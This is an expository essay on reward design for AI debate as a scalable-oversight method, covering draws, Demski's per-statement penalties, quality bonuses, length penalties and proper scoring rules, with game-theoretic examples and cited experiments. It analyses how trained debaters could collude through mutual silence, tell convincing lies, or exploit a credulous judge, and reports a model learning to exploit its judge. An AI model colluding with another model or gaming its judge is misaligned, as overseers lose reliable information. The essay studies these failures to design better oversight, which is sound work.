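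Kovařík drew a general conclusion from his example: any departure from fully adversarial rewards is likely to make debaters weigh exposing a flaw against maintaining the total reward they divide. He suggested imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and being wary of any rule that would give such people a conflict of interest. Demski accepts the argument against the penalty but treats the general conclusion as a further step. The calculation supports the general conclusion if that conclusion is read broadly. A draw worth less than 0.5 gives debaters a reason to withhold objections that are hard to follow, and a draw worth more than 0.5 gives them a reason to make such objections and to make them harder to follow.

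The payoff for a draw can determine whether a debate is constant-sum. In the discussion under Demski's post, Rohin Shah, who later worked on the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues, suggested letting the judge answer "I don't know", in which case the debaters would either get no reward or split it. He mentioned both options in passing, but only the split keeps the total constant. Kovařík had argued against giving neither debater a reward.

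### Draws in a training experiment

Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws when they trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems. They report, in part of one sentence, that these preliminary debates did about as well as a single-player baseline or worse. In the baseline, the proposer trains against the judge's verdicts without a critic. Debate without draws did better than this baseline in their main experiments, so allowing draws may have removed debate's advantage.

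They don't say what a draw paid, whether the judge or a debater could declare one, or how many runs they did, and they give no accuracy figures. The same sentence also covers runs with frozen critics, critic models that don't learn during training. They conclude from both sets of runs that the critic must train together with the proposer. That is a natural conclusion from the runs with frozen critics, but it isn't clear how it follows from the runs with draws.

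At least three explanations fit the result. Setting the reward for a draw too low could have led the critic to withhold difficult objections, while setting it too high could have rewarded both players for confusing the judge. Even a reward of exactly 0.5 could have slowed learning. If a judge declares a draw in half of all debates, regardless of the arguments, the average rewards for good and bad solutions differ by half as much as they otherwise would, so random variation in the verdicts makes the difference harder to detect.

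The main experiments already contained something close to a draw, since each player received 0.5 whenever the judge's eight votes split 4–4. A designer can therefore get a constant-sum draw by averaging votes, without giving the judge a third option.

In these experiments, the default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but a critic that persuaded the judge to accept one earned nothing. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. By then it attacked and nitpicked in the same way whether its prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest case against the proposer. Demski's proposal is meant to make conceding the better choice for a debater who has nothing true to say against the other side.

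### Points for each statement

Demski assumes that if a proposal is bad, some explanation would convince the judge that it is bad. He calls an explanation that overturns a proposal or an argument a defeater. Training a system only to find defeaters would not be enough, because it could learn to invent convincing but false objections to almost anything. So he also assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. If both assumptions hold, somebody can always expose a false argument, and the reward has to encourage debaters to expose false arguments and discourage them from inventing any at every stage of the debate.

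He doubts that one verdict at the end can do this. A debater who has already lost the argument would still have reason to contest every honest statement, because a slim chance of winning is better than none. He proposes scoring each statement as the debate goes along instead.

- One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns to speak.
- After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one, on the assumption that nobody will go on to defeat the new statement.
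- If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A speaker who concedes or fails to convince the judge gets 0.
- The debate stops with some probability after each turn, or when neither debater has more to say. The points add up over the debate.

In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. AI 1 suggests buying a kitten. AI 2 objects that the person may soon have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work every day until the money runs out, which would make the person popular. The judge finds this convincing. AI 1 replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten if necessary, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would eat few of the donuts. The judge finds this convincing too, and AI 2 concedes.

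| Turn | Judge's ruling | AI 1's total | AI 2's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 1 proposes a kitten | none | 0 | 0 |
| AI 2 objects and proposes donuts | for AI 2 | −2 | 1 |
| AI 1 answers both points | for AI 1 | −1 | −1 |
| AI 2 concedes | none | −1 | −1 |

Each successful attack lowers the combined total by 1. Kalai and Kalai's split divides the rewards of +1 and −2 into a competitive part of +1.5 and −1.5 and a common-interest part of −0.5 for each debater. No rescaling makes the game zero-sum, because whichever debater is attacked loses twice what the attacker gains, and a rescaling that balanced one debater's attacks would make the other's more lopsided. The debaters therefore share an interest in keeping the number of successful attacks low. In the example, both would have finished with 0 instead of −1 if AI 2 had conceded immediately, and the person would still have been advised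 to buy the kitten.

The intended outcome is an equilibrium in which both debaters make only honest statements and concede when they have none to make. In this equilibrium, a debater who makes a false statement expects the opponent to refute it at once. A debater who points out a real flaw gains a point and keeps it, because the honest opponent concedes instead of inventing a reply. Because points accumulate, a debater who has already lied once faces the same choice as before. It cannot recover its lost points by changing the final verdict, and another lie puts 2 more points at risk.

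### When conceding beats a false reply

Suppose a debater has just lost an exchange to an honest objection. It can concede and get nothing more, or it can make a false reply that convinces the judge for the moment. Let q be the probability that the debate ends after each ruling. The false reply gains 1 point immediately. With probability 1 − q the debate continues, the honest opponent refutes the reply, and the debater loses 2. On average, the false reply earns

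1 − 2(1 − q) = 2q − 1.

This is negative only if q is below one half. Demski says that the debate must continue "with sufficient probability", which for his numbers means more than half the time after each ruling. A debater who keeps lying after each refutation repeats the same bet, so persistence doesn't change the sign.

If the loser of an exchange lost 1 point instead of 2, the scoring would be zero-sum, and a false reply would earn 1 − (1 − q) = q on average. This is positive whenever the debate has any chance of ending, because the liar might get the last word.

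| Chance that the debate ends after a ruling | False reply if the loser pays 2 | False reply if the loser pays 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

A larger penalty allows shorter debates. If the penalty for losing is L points, conceding is better when q is below 1 − 1/L, so a penalty of 4 works when q is below 0.75. No finite penalty works if the debaters know which turn is last, because nobody can answer a lie told on that turn.

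Subtracting the opponent's score from each debater's own would reward lying again here, although it removed the shared interest from the reward rules based on the judge's probability. Each successful attack would be worth +3 to the speaker and −3 to the opponent, so a false reply would earn 3 − 3(1 − q) = 3q.

The calculation so far assumes that the honest debater always refutes the false reply. If it succeeds only with probability r, the false reply earns 1 − 2(1 − q)r on average, which is negative only if r is greater than 1/(2(1 − q)). At q = 0.1, the honest debater has to succeed more than about 56% of the time.

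The same formula applies to an honest debater deciding whether to expose a lie. If its objection convinces the judge, the liar may answer with a false reply. Let s be the probability that this reply works, and suppose the honest debater then gives up. The objection earns 1 − 2(1 − q)s on average, so at q = 0.1 the honest debater should speak only if s is below 56%. The penalty discourages anyone, honest or lying, who expects to lose the next exchange more than about half the time. With a penalty of 1, the honest debater would gain on average by objecting even if it were certain to face a convincing false reply.

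Demski reaches much the same condition informally. Leaving aside the chance that the debate ends, exposing a lie risks 2 points to gain 1, so a debater who does it must think the refutation is at least twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest answer to it. He concludes that the rule encourages honesty only if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth. A general argument would need a stronger condition, because lies and refutations vary in difficulty. The easiest lie to defend would have to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation.

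### Silence that pays both debaters

A commenter on the post said the standard argument against a non-zero-sum debate game is that it may give the debaters an incentive to collude. The commenter was probably Beth Barnes, since the comment also pointed Demski to "our most recent debate rules". *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves.

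Demski had already noticed something similar in his own game. If the debaters can always find a reply that fools the judge, the speaker can gain 1 point each turn while the opponent loses 2. After ten such turns, five by each debater, both have −5, whereas both would have 0 if neither had attacked. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that the players take turns and either can resign to stop its losses. A debater who doubts the opponent's honesty may do best to resign as early as possible.

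Resigning leaves the proposal unchallenged, so the judge can end up accepting a lie. The second debater resigns if the opening proposal is false and it expects a convincing false reply to any honest objection. If it objected, it would gain 1 for exposing the lie and lose 2 to the false reply, while the proposer would lose 2 and gain 1, so both would end at −1. If it resigns, both get 0, which leaves the debaters better off and the judge worse off, even though neither debater is doing the other a favour.

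Demski replied to the comment by arguing that short-sighted training would prevent collusion, since a system trained to take the best immediate reward would defect in a prisoner's dilemma. That may work against agreements that need patience, but it doesn't cover this case. The second debater concedes because it expects to lose 2 points on the next turn. A system trained to ignore that turn would never concede, because it would consider only the 1 point for a convincing attack, and the penalty meant to deter lies would not affect its choice. The scheme therefore needs debaters that look one ruling ahead, which is enough to make silence attractive.

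Such silence matters because a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms, as Barnes noted on the podcast AXRP (2021). Under Demski's rule, a judge who hears a concession has to work out why the debater conceded. Suppose half of all proposals are true. If the second debater concedes to every true proposal and no false ones, every conceded proposal is true. If it also concedes to half of the false proposals, only two-thirds of conceded proposals are true. If it concedes to everything, the judge learns nothing from a concession.

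The transcripts look the same in all of these cases. Demski points out that the second debater also concedes as soon as the rules allow in the honest equilibrium, because it has no honest objection to an honest proposal. A short debate is therefore not evidence that training has gone wrong. Short debates also give the model little practice in the later turns, where it is supposed to learn to refute lies. To tell honest concessions from cautious ones, a designer would need to use questions with known answers, or give the second debater false proposals and see whether it objects.

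### Whether zero-sum rules would do

In a comment exchange with Demski, Shah questioned whether the penalty of 2 was necessary. He argued that a zero-sum reward based on one verdict at the end also has an honest equilibrium under Demski's own assumptions. If every false argument has a convincing refutation, an honest debater can always answer a lie. If true arguments also reach a point where no convincing false reply remains, and the debate is long enough to reach it, the honest debater gets the last word, so honesty wins and is the only equilibrium.

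Demski worried about a debater whose opponent has already given the true answer. If the judge gives only a single final verdict, the debater is certain to lose by conceding. But if the judge can be swayed back and forth indefinitely, a debater who keeps arguing has an even chance of speaking last and winning. Shah replied that this problem affects only the second debater. The first still does best by giving the true answer, and a user can take that answer. If both debaters choose their answers at the same time, Shah expected both to be honest. Demski accepted that this is an equilibrium but called it very weak, because a debater might do just as well by lying and starting an endless exchange.

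The disagreement depends on whether convincing false replies can run out. If they can, debates end in the honest debater's favour, without the endless exchanges the penalty is meant to prevent. If they cannot, every statement, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge. Shah argued that in this case no scoring rule based on the judge's decisions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes an honest statement from a dishonest one. Demski's rule would also add a bad equilibrium, in which the first debater lies and the second concedes for fear of a false reply. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

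Demski then added a note to the post conceding that he gives little argument for preferring scoring that isn't zero-sum. He still preferred a weaker assumption than Shah's, that convincing lies may always exist but are harder to find during training than honest refutations. A model that starts out mostly honest might then stay honest, because the small changes made in training would produce clumsy lies that the opponent easily refutes. But he recognised that this assumption also weakens the case for his rule, because if lies are hard enough to find, a dishonest debater can't keep arguing forever under ordinary scoring either. He concluded in the comments that the circumstances would have to be "pretty weird" for the rule to be useful.

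Demski had allowed that some zero-sum rule might also make a beaten debater prefer to concede. Neither he nor Shah gave an example, but we can get one by raising the stakes as the debate goes on. Let the first successful attack transfer 1 point from the loser to the winner, the next 2 points, the next 4, and so on. A debater who has lost the first exchange can gain 2 points by a false reply, but then loses 4 with probability 1 − q. On average, the reply earns

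2 − 4(1 − q) = 2(2q − 1),

which is negative when q is below one half, exactly as under Demski's rule. Every point that one debater loses goes to the other, so the two cannot both gain from silence.

This rule has weaknesses too. The stakes grow quickly, so a few long debates could dominate the training signal. A limit on the number of turns would also give the largest prize to whoever spoke last. An honest debater who expected a convincing false reply might still not object, because the stakes would double in the next exchange. But the example shows that a designer can make a beaten debater prefer to concede, by making a lie risk more than it gains, without lowering the debaters' combined reward each time someone exposes a flaw. Demski's argument links that preference to the lower combined reward.

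### Penalties for detected lies

Demski also has an argument for his game that does not depend on the endless exchange. Suppose researchers could detect from a neural network's internals when it was lying, or was thinking about how to persuade the judge instead of about the question, and could subtract reward for detected lies. Demski argues that this wouldn't suit ordinary debate, where he expects the first debater to give the best answer and the second to look for a plausible lie. The penalty would punish the second debater for doing what its role requires, and training might make no progress. In his game, both debaters can be honest, because the second can concede without losing reward.

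How far this objection applies depends on how a debate assigns roles. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters may give the same true answer, so neither has to lie. The problem is more serious when experiments give debaters opposite answers to defend. As Kenton and colleagues note, Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater the incorrect answer half the time. A penalty for lying would fall on whichever debater had to defend that answer, however well it argued. In Kenton and colleagues' design, the critic can avoid lying by confirming a correct solution, but it then gives up its reward from the judge.

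A reliable lie detector could also replace the extra point in Demski's penalty. When each successful attack transfers 1 point from the loser to the winner, a false reply earns only q on average. If q = 0.1, a detector that catches one lie in five, combined with a 1-point fine, takes 0.2 points from a liar on average. This exceeds the 0.1 points gained from a false reply, so conceding is the better choice. An honest debater would be fined only for false alarms, so it would still have a reason to object even when it expected a false reply. The 2-point penalty, by contrast, applies to whoever loses an exchange, honest or not.

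Demski calls the advantage of his game fragile. A designer would normally want each debater to give at least one answer, so that the judge can compare two. But if the first answer is very good, this requirement could force the second debater to lie, and a penalty for lying would again punish that debater for following the rules. Demski would therefore let the second debater resign without answering, even though the judge would then often see only one answer.

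## Bonuses and penalties added to the verdict

A verdict only compares the two sides, so a debater can win with a bad answer if its opponent's is worse. To encourage good answers, a designer may give each debater its share of the verdict plus a weight L times a quality score. Kovařík imagined something similar, a reward for both debaters when both propose something good. Designers also subtract reward for speeches that are too long or badly formatted. All of these additions make the debaters' combined reward vary, but not all of them give the debaters a reason to hold back from attacking each other.

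### One bonus each, or one for the whole debate

Suppose each debater knows of a flaw in the other's case and can expose it or stay silent. The judge's probability p starts at 0.5, and exposing a flaw moves it by 0.1 in favour of the debater who exposes it. Quality starts at 1, and the judge takes off 0.5 for each exposed flaw. L is 0.3. The designer can score each debater's case separately, or give both debaters the same bonus for the quality of the debate as a whole. Each cell gives A's reward and then B's.

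| Bonus | Both silent | Only A exposes | Both expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Separate | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.65 |
| Shared | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Separate bonuses create a prisoner's dilemma. Exposing the opponent's flaw earns a debater an extra 0.10 whatever the opponent does, but each debater gets 0.65 if both do it and 0.80 if neither does.

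The shared bonus removes the dilemma but favors the wrong choice, which is to stay silent about flaws. A debater who exposes a flaw gains 0.10 from the verdict but loses 0.15 from the bonus, so silence is better whatever the other debater does.

In this symmetric example, p ends at 0.5 whether the debate exposes both flaws or neither. But if it exposes neither, the judge rates both flawed cases as flawless, so the quality score is wrong and each debater collects the full bonus of 0.30.

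More generally, if exposing a flaw moves p by g and lowers the shared quality score by d, exposing it pays only if

Ld < g.

Here that means L must be below 0.2. At L = 0.1, the shared bonus also produces a prisoner's dilemma, in which each debater gets 0.60 if both stay silent and 0.50 if both expose each other. At any positive L, both debaters do better under mutual silence than under mutual exposure, by Ld each with separate bonuses and 2Ld each with a shared one.

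The condition also has to hold for every flaw, and a flaw can have a small g and a large d. If the judge already gives A a probability of 0.95, exposing another flaw in B's case might move p by only 0.02 and still lower the quality score by 0.5. A would then expose the flaw only if L were below 0.04. A weight that is low enough for a close debate can therefore still deter a debater who is far ahead from exposing a flaw.

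All of this happens because the score falls only when the judge learns of a flaw. A designer could avoid the problem by having the judge score each answer before the debate starts, since nothing said later would change the bonus. But this would reward answers that look good to an unaided judge, which is the weakness of ordinary human feedback that debate is supposed to fix.

### Paying for the difference in quality

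The designer can restore a constant sum by rewarding each debater for the difference between its own quality score and its opponent's. A receives p + L(QA − QB) and B receives 1 − p + L(QB − QA), where QA and QB are their quality scores. The rewards are then 0.50 each if neither exposes a flaw, 0.75 and 0.25 if only A does, and 0.50 each if both do. Exposing a flaw now earns 0.25 instead of 0.10, because the attacker also gains when its opponent's score falls. If the whole debate had a single score, the subtraction would cancel the bonus.

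The drawback is that two excellent answers earn no more than two terrible ones, since every tie gives each debater 0.50. A debater still has an incentive to improve, because raising its own score by 0.1 earns it 0.03 more, exactly as with a separate bonus. But it gains nothing from work that helps both sides equally, such as clearing up an ambiguity in the question. In self-play, the average reward also stays at 0.50 regardless of answer quality, so the designer has to measure quality in some other way.

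Rewarding the difference also rewards a debater for lowering the opponent's score. A baseless objection that lowers it by 0.1 adds the same 0.03 to the debater's reward as a real improvement, on top of any effect on the verdict. Under a separate bonus, such an objection raises the debater's reward only if it affects the verdict.

An experiment without debaters suggests that comparison by itself is a poor safeguard against a model exploiting its judge. Kenton and colleagues showed a judge two solutions to the same mathematics problem, from separate attempts by one model, and gave a reward of 1 to the solution it selected and 0 to the other. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Kenton and colleagues had hoped that an incorrect solution would be less convincing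 next to a correct one. No debater pointed out errors, so we can't infer from this experiment how a difference bonus would work in a debate.

Another option is to keep the absolute score and pay it to somebody who isn't debating. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained a system to choose treatments for patients with sepsis and wanted its choices to be easy to justify. For each decision, two separate debaters argued for the system's choice and for the choice of a baseline system. They took turns citing facts about the patient, up to three each, and a model of a human judge decided which choice had better support. One debater received +1 and the other −1, or both received 0 in a tie. The system choosing the treatments received

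(1 − λ) × treatment reward + λ × debate reward,

where λ sets the weight of the debate.

The judge strongly favoured the choices of systems trained this way over those of a system trained on the treatment reward alone, and their treatments were almost as good. The debaters did not receive the treatment reward, so they could not gain by going easy on each other. The reward came from the patient data, so hiding a weakness from the judge could not raise it. This second protection is unavailable on questions for which nobody has an independent measure of success, which is where debate is most needed. The first protection could carry over to debates in which one model both answers and argues, if the designer gave the quality bonus only for the turn that gives the answer and trained the later turns on the verdict alone.

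### Debaters judged only on their own answers

If the designer drops the comparison and rewards each debater only for the judge's opinion of its own answer, exposing a flaw lowers the opponent's reward but doesn't raise the attacker's. In the example, every choice is then a best reply to every other, and if writing an objection reduced a debater's payoff even slightly, silence would be strictly better.

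Elasky and Nakasako used a design of this kind in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026). Two language models each proposed a solution and then debated. The judge, a weaker model, could decide that both were right or both wrong. On programming tasks with models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the judge endorsed wrong solutions 90% of the time after a debate, 39% of the time when each proposer argued for its own solution without replying to the other, and 30% of the time when it saw only the solutions. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after separate arguments. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge sees two debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right.

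The debaters weren't trained, so the figures reflect a credulous judge rather than debaters who had learned not to criticise each other. But if each debater had received a reward of 1 when the judge endorsed its solution, a wrong solution would have earned 0.90 on average after a debate and 0.30 without any arguments. Training on that reward would have favoured wrong answers that came with a debate.

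The two researchers, now working with Naman Goyal, abandoned the dual-proposer design early in their next project because they realised that debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge assesses each one only on the quality of its final answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses one proposer and one critic instead. The critic can agree or disagree with the proposed solution, and both can win or lose.

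They tried this format on five pairs of debater and judge models, again without training. For three pairs, the judge assessed solutions more accurately than when the proposer argued alone, and endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic's opening statement accounted for almost all of the gain. But the critic was following a prompt, and the result might not hold after training if the critic can also win by agreeing.

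Suppose the critic sees a flawed solution. If it agrees with the solution, the judge accepts it with probability 0.7. If it objects, it convinces the judge with probability 0.6. If the critic earns 1 whenever the verdict matches its position, it earns 0.7 on average by agreeing and 0.6 by objecting. The proposer earns 0.7 on average if the critic agrees and 0.4 if the critic objects. Both therefore earn more when the critic agrees, but the judge then accepts the flawed solution more often.

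The same researchers have since described a training reward that avoids this. When proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and otherwise receive nothing. If the amounts are all 1 and the judge decides who is wrong, objecting in the example earns the critic 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while agreeing earns −0.3. Even the proposer does slightly better with an objection, at −0.2 instead of −0.3. The combined reward varies, but it falls when the two agree on an answer that the judge rejects, so they have a shared reason not to spare each other.

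This works better when the judge catches more errors without help. If z is the chance that the judge rejects the flawed solution after the critic has approved it, the critic does better by objecting when the objection's chance of success exceeds (1 − z)/2. This threshold is 35% in the example and 45% for a judge who catches only one such error in ten. Once the debaters have agreed on a wrong answer, they also both benefit from defending it well.

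### Costs that depend only on a debater's own choices

Penalties for length and format look similar to quality bonuses, because the opponent doesn't receive what a debater loses. If the penalty depends only on a debater's own strategy, though, the game keeps the best replies of a constant-sum game. Let cA(a) be A's penalty when it plays strategy a, and cB(b) be B's penalty when it plays b. The rewards are

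uA = p(a, b) − cA(a) and uB = 1 − p(a, b) − cB(b).

Now imagine a second game in which each debater also receives an amount equal to the other's penalty:

wA = uA + cB(b) and wB = uB + cA(a).

The penalties cancel in the total, so wA + wB = 1. When A compares two strategies, a and a′, against the same b, cB(b) is the same in both cases and drops out:

wA(a, b) − wA(a′, b) = uA(a, b) − uA(a′, b).

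The same is true for B, and for averages over random choices. Each debater therefore has the same best replies in both games, so the games have the same equilibria and the original game is strategically zero-sum.

Kaźmierowski (2024), in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, gives this proof for a game in which two commanders distribute troops over several battlefields and lose some payoff for the troops they use. The last step relies on a lemma by Moulin and Vial. Economists use the same idea for contests in which rivals exert effort to win a prize. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* lists contests among its examples of games equivalent to zero-sum ones. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) turns payoffs that include a deduction for effort into a pair, K and 1 − K, to prove that an equilibrium exists.

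The equilibria are interchangeable because they are those of a constant-sum game, but their payoffs can differ. In one of Kaźmierowski's examples, each commander can send up to two units, and each unit sent reduces that commander's payoff by 1. There are two battlefields, each worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. In one equilibrium, neither commander sends any units and both get 0. In another, both send one unit to each battlefield, so all the fights are tied and both get −2.

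A penalty on long speeches can create the same waste. For example, a long speech might move p by 0.1 against a short one and lower its author's payoff by 0.04.

| Rewards | Both short | Only A long | Both long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As paid | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.40 | 0.46, 0.46 |
| With the opponent's penalty added | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.50 |

In both versions, each debater does better with a long speech whatever the other does. Under the rewards they actually receive, both would gain if they both kept their speeches short. Whether doing so is collusion depends on what the extra words would have contained. If they were padding, the judge loses nothing and the designer gets the short speeches the penalty was meant to produce, but if they explained real flaws, the judge ends up less well informed.

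A truce is possible in these games but not in strictly competitive ones, which Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed are just rescaled zero-sum games. A truce is still hard to keep in a single debate. *Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) studies shared random signals that assign each player a move, where neither player would gain by ignoring the signal. It shows that a game is strategically zero-sum exactly when no such signal can improve on any equilibrium in which both players use all of their moves with some probability. A signal can sometimes improve on equilibria that leave some moves unused. For instance, the commanders who get −2 each could both get 0 if each expected the other to send nothing. In the table of speeches, no signal would help, because a long speech is always the better reply.

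Debaters may not expose flaws even if their game is strategically zero-sum, meaning that it has the same best replies as a zero-sum game. Both quality bonuses in the flaw example meet this condition. A separate bonus leaves the best replies unchanged, while the shared bonus affects them in the same way as a 0.15 penalty on any debater who exposes a flaw. The debaters are as opposed as before, but under the shared bonus, exposing a flaw loses a debater more than it gains. A length penalty also makes exposing a flaw a net loss if the flaw is worth 0.1 and the extra words needed to explain it are penalized by 0.12.

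If the penalty is high enough to keep both debaters within the limit, neither is penalized and their rewards add up to 1. For example, raising the penalty on the long speech from 0.04 to 0.12 makes the short speech the better choice for both. Each then gets 0.50, and no agreement between them could raise both rewards.

### Longer exchanges

The proof assumes that a debater's penalty depends only on that debater's own choices. In a debate with several turns, a strategy is a plan for how to respond to whatever the opponent says, so the length of a speech depends on both debaters. If A plans to answer every objection and B lists ten, A's reply gets longer and its penalty grows. A's penalty then no longer cancels out of wB when B compares a short attack with a long one, so the two games can have different best replies.

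The error is limited by how far one debater can change the other's penalty. Suppose the opponent's behaviour can change the penalty for any given plan by at most δ. If we replace each plan's penalty with the midpoint of its range, each penalty is wrong by at most δ/2, and a comparison between two plans is wrong by at most δ. So at an equilibrium of the constant-sum game built from these midpoints, neither debater can gain more than δ in the real game by switching plans. If an attack can add 0.02 to the opponent's penalty and good arguments move p by 0.1, the approximation is fairly good. It is poor if debaters can force each other into replies whose penalties are as large as the verdict's value.

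A designer might want to remove the truce by actually adding each debater's penalty to the other's reward, as in the second game. If each debater gives one speech and both write at the same time, this would make the rewards sum to a constant without changing either debater's best strategy. If debaters can reply to each other, it would reward baiting. Suppose B raises a string of trivial objections that would move p by 0.05 in B's favor if A ignored them but have no effect if A answers, and answering adds 0.03 to A's penalty. A does better to answer. B gains nothing from this under the ordinary penalty, but gains 0.03 if it receives A's penalty.

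### Word limits and format penalties in training

Kenton and colleagues used both kinds of penalty when they trained a proposer and a critic on the judge's votes. They limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words to stop the critic from winning through length, and penalized speeches over the limit in proportion to the excess. The proposer's solution had no word limit.

In the version with one solution and one critique, only the critic can receive this penalty, and the critic controls the length of its own text. The proposer has some influence over that length, since some errors take longer to explain than others, but it gains nothing when the critic is penalised. It does gain if the limit prevents the critic from explaining an error, because the judge may then accept the solution. The reward therefore favours solutions whose errors are hard to describe in 100 words, and would do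 so even if the rewards always added up to 1.

A truce is harder to arrange when only the critic faces a length penalty. If the critic shortens an overlong critique, it avoids the penalty but loses votes to the proposer. When it loses more than it saves, the proposer would have to give some votes back, for instance by arguing less persuasively. Suppose the critic loses 0.10 in votes by writing a shorter critique but saves 0.05 in penalties, and the proposer gives back 0.07. The proposer ends up 0.03 ahead and the critic 0.02. But the proposer writes its solution first, so it would have to make its concession before seeing whether the critic shortened the critique.

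Kenton and colleagues also ran debates with a rebuttal, which was subject to the word limit too. The critic's attack can lengthen the proposer's reply, as with the ten objections. Their training method limits the effect on the critic, who gets no credit for any penalty the proposer incurs later. The method picks one turn at random, holds the earlier turns fixed, and samples several versions of that turn. It then compares different critiques of the same solution by their votes and their own length.

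The format penalty replaces a player's reward instead of being added to it. A response without a valid section of private reasoning gets −1 in place of whatever the player would have earned, and a solution without a properly marked final answer also has its reward replaced with a negative one. The size of the penalty therefore depends on the opponent, a case the proof for additive costs doesn't cover. For example, a player with 90% of the votes loses 1.9 by making a formatting error, while a player with 10% loses 1.1.

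In practice the difference probably matters little. If a player makes such errors with a fixed probability φ, whatever it argues, its expected reward is

(1 − φ)r − φ,

where r is its share of the votes. This is r multiplied by a positive number, with a constant subtracted, so the player's best replies don't change. At φ = 0.02 the reward is 0.98r − 0.02. A player who can control its formatting will always prefer a valid response within the word limit, which never earns less than 0. Best replies could change if some useful way of arguing, such as longer private reasoning, also made errors more likely. A player who expected to win would then have more reason to avoid it than one who expected to lose.

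Format rules can do harm even without a critic. In a separate experiment without one, Kenton and colleagues asked the model to write its solutions as short numbered steps and subtracted reward for violations, hoping to make errors easier for the judge to find. Accuracy peaked lower than it did without the rule and then fell faster. They suspect that the model put effort into the format instead of the mathematics.

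## Proper scoring rules for the judge and for the debaters

The reward designs so far use the judge's probability p and assume it is what the judge believes, but none of them gives the judge a reason to state that belief honestly. A proper scoring rule does, because it rewards a stated probability according to what turns out to be true. Scoring the judge this way doesn't change the sum of the debaters' rewards, but asking the debaters for probabilities and scoring those may give them a new way to raise their combined reward. Forecasting researchers have known about this possibility since the 1980s.

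### Why an honest report earns the most

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r that some event will happen. The two best-known scoring rules pay as follows.

| Rule | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − r)² | 1 − r² |
| Logarithmic | ln r | ln(1 − r) |

The quadratic rule comes from Brier, who published it in 1950. A forecaster who believes that the event has probability b, and reports r, expects to receive

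b(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − b)(1 − r²) = 1 − b(1 − b) − (r − b)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r = b and lowers the forecaster's expected score otherwise. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 expects to lose 0.04. The quadratic rule is therefore strictly proper, which means that reporting the real belief gives a higher expected score than any other report. A rule is proper, but not strictly so, if some other report can match that expected score but none can exceed it.

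The linear rule, which makes the debaters' rewards constant-sum, is a bad way to reward a judge. Suppose a judge who reports probability r that A is right receives r if A is right and 1 − r if A is wrong. A judge who believes this probability is 0.7 expects a reward of 0.58 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 1. Any judge who leans even slightly towards one side does best by reporting 1 if they favour A and 0 if they favour B.

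### Paying the judge for accuracy

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, paid judges in points by a logarithmic rule. Most of their debaters were students on New York University's debate team. The debaters argued about science-fiction stories that they could read and the judge could not, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to go on. The judge's score was

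log₂(p\*) − 0.05t,

where p\* is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50–50 and stops at once gets −1, and the best possible score is 0.

Michael and colleagues prove that this rule is strictly proper for any number of possible answers, using a definition from Gneiting and Raftery (2007). Suppose the judge believes that answer i has probability qᵢ but states rᵢ. The expected loss from stating r instead of q is

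Σ qᵢ(log qᵢ − log rᵢ).

The length penalty has dropped out, since it is the same whatever the judge states at the end. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. By a result called Gibbs' inequality, it is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. The inequality follows from the fact that ln z is less than z − 1 unless z = 1. Putting z = rᵢ/qᵢ gives

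Σ qᵢ ln(rᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ (rᵢ − qᵢ) = 0,

so the expected loss cannot be negative.

The length penalty affects when the judge stops. In a debate of unlimited length, the debaters could end up quoting the entire story, and Michael and colleagues wanted to know how well judges do with limited time. They set the penalty at 0.05 per round because a judge at 90% would then gain from another round even if it raised the judge's confidence by only 2 points. But a judge whose 90% is well founded can't expect the next round to raise it on average, because the judge would already have allowed for any rise it could foresee. For that judge, another round makes up for the penalty if it will move the probability by about 7.5 points, with up and down equally likely. The penalty was thus a stronger reason to stop than the 2-point example suggests. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped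 after a single round. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round also discouraged judges from continuing.

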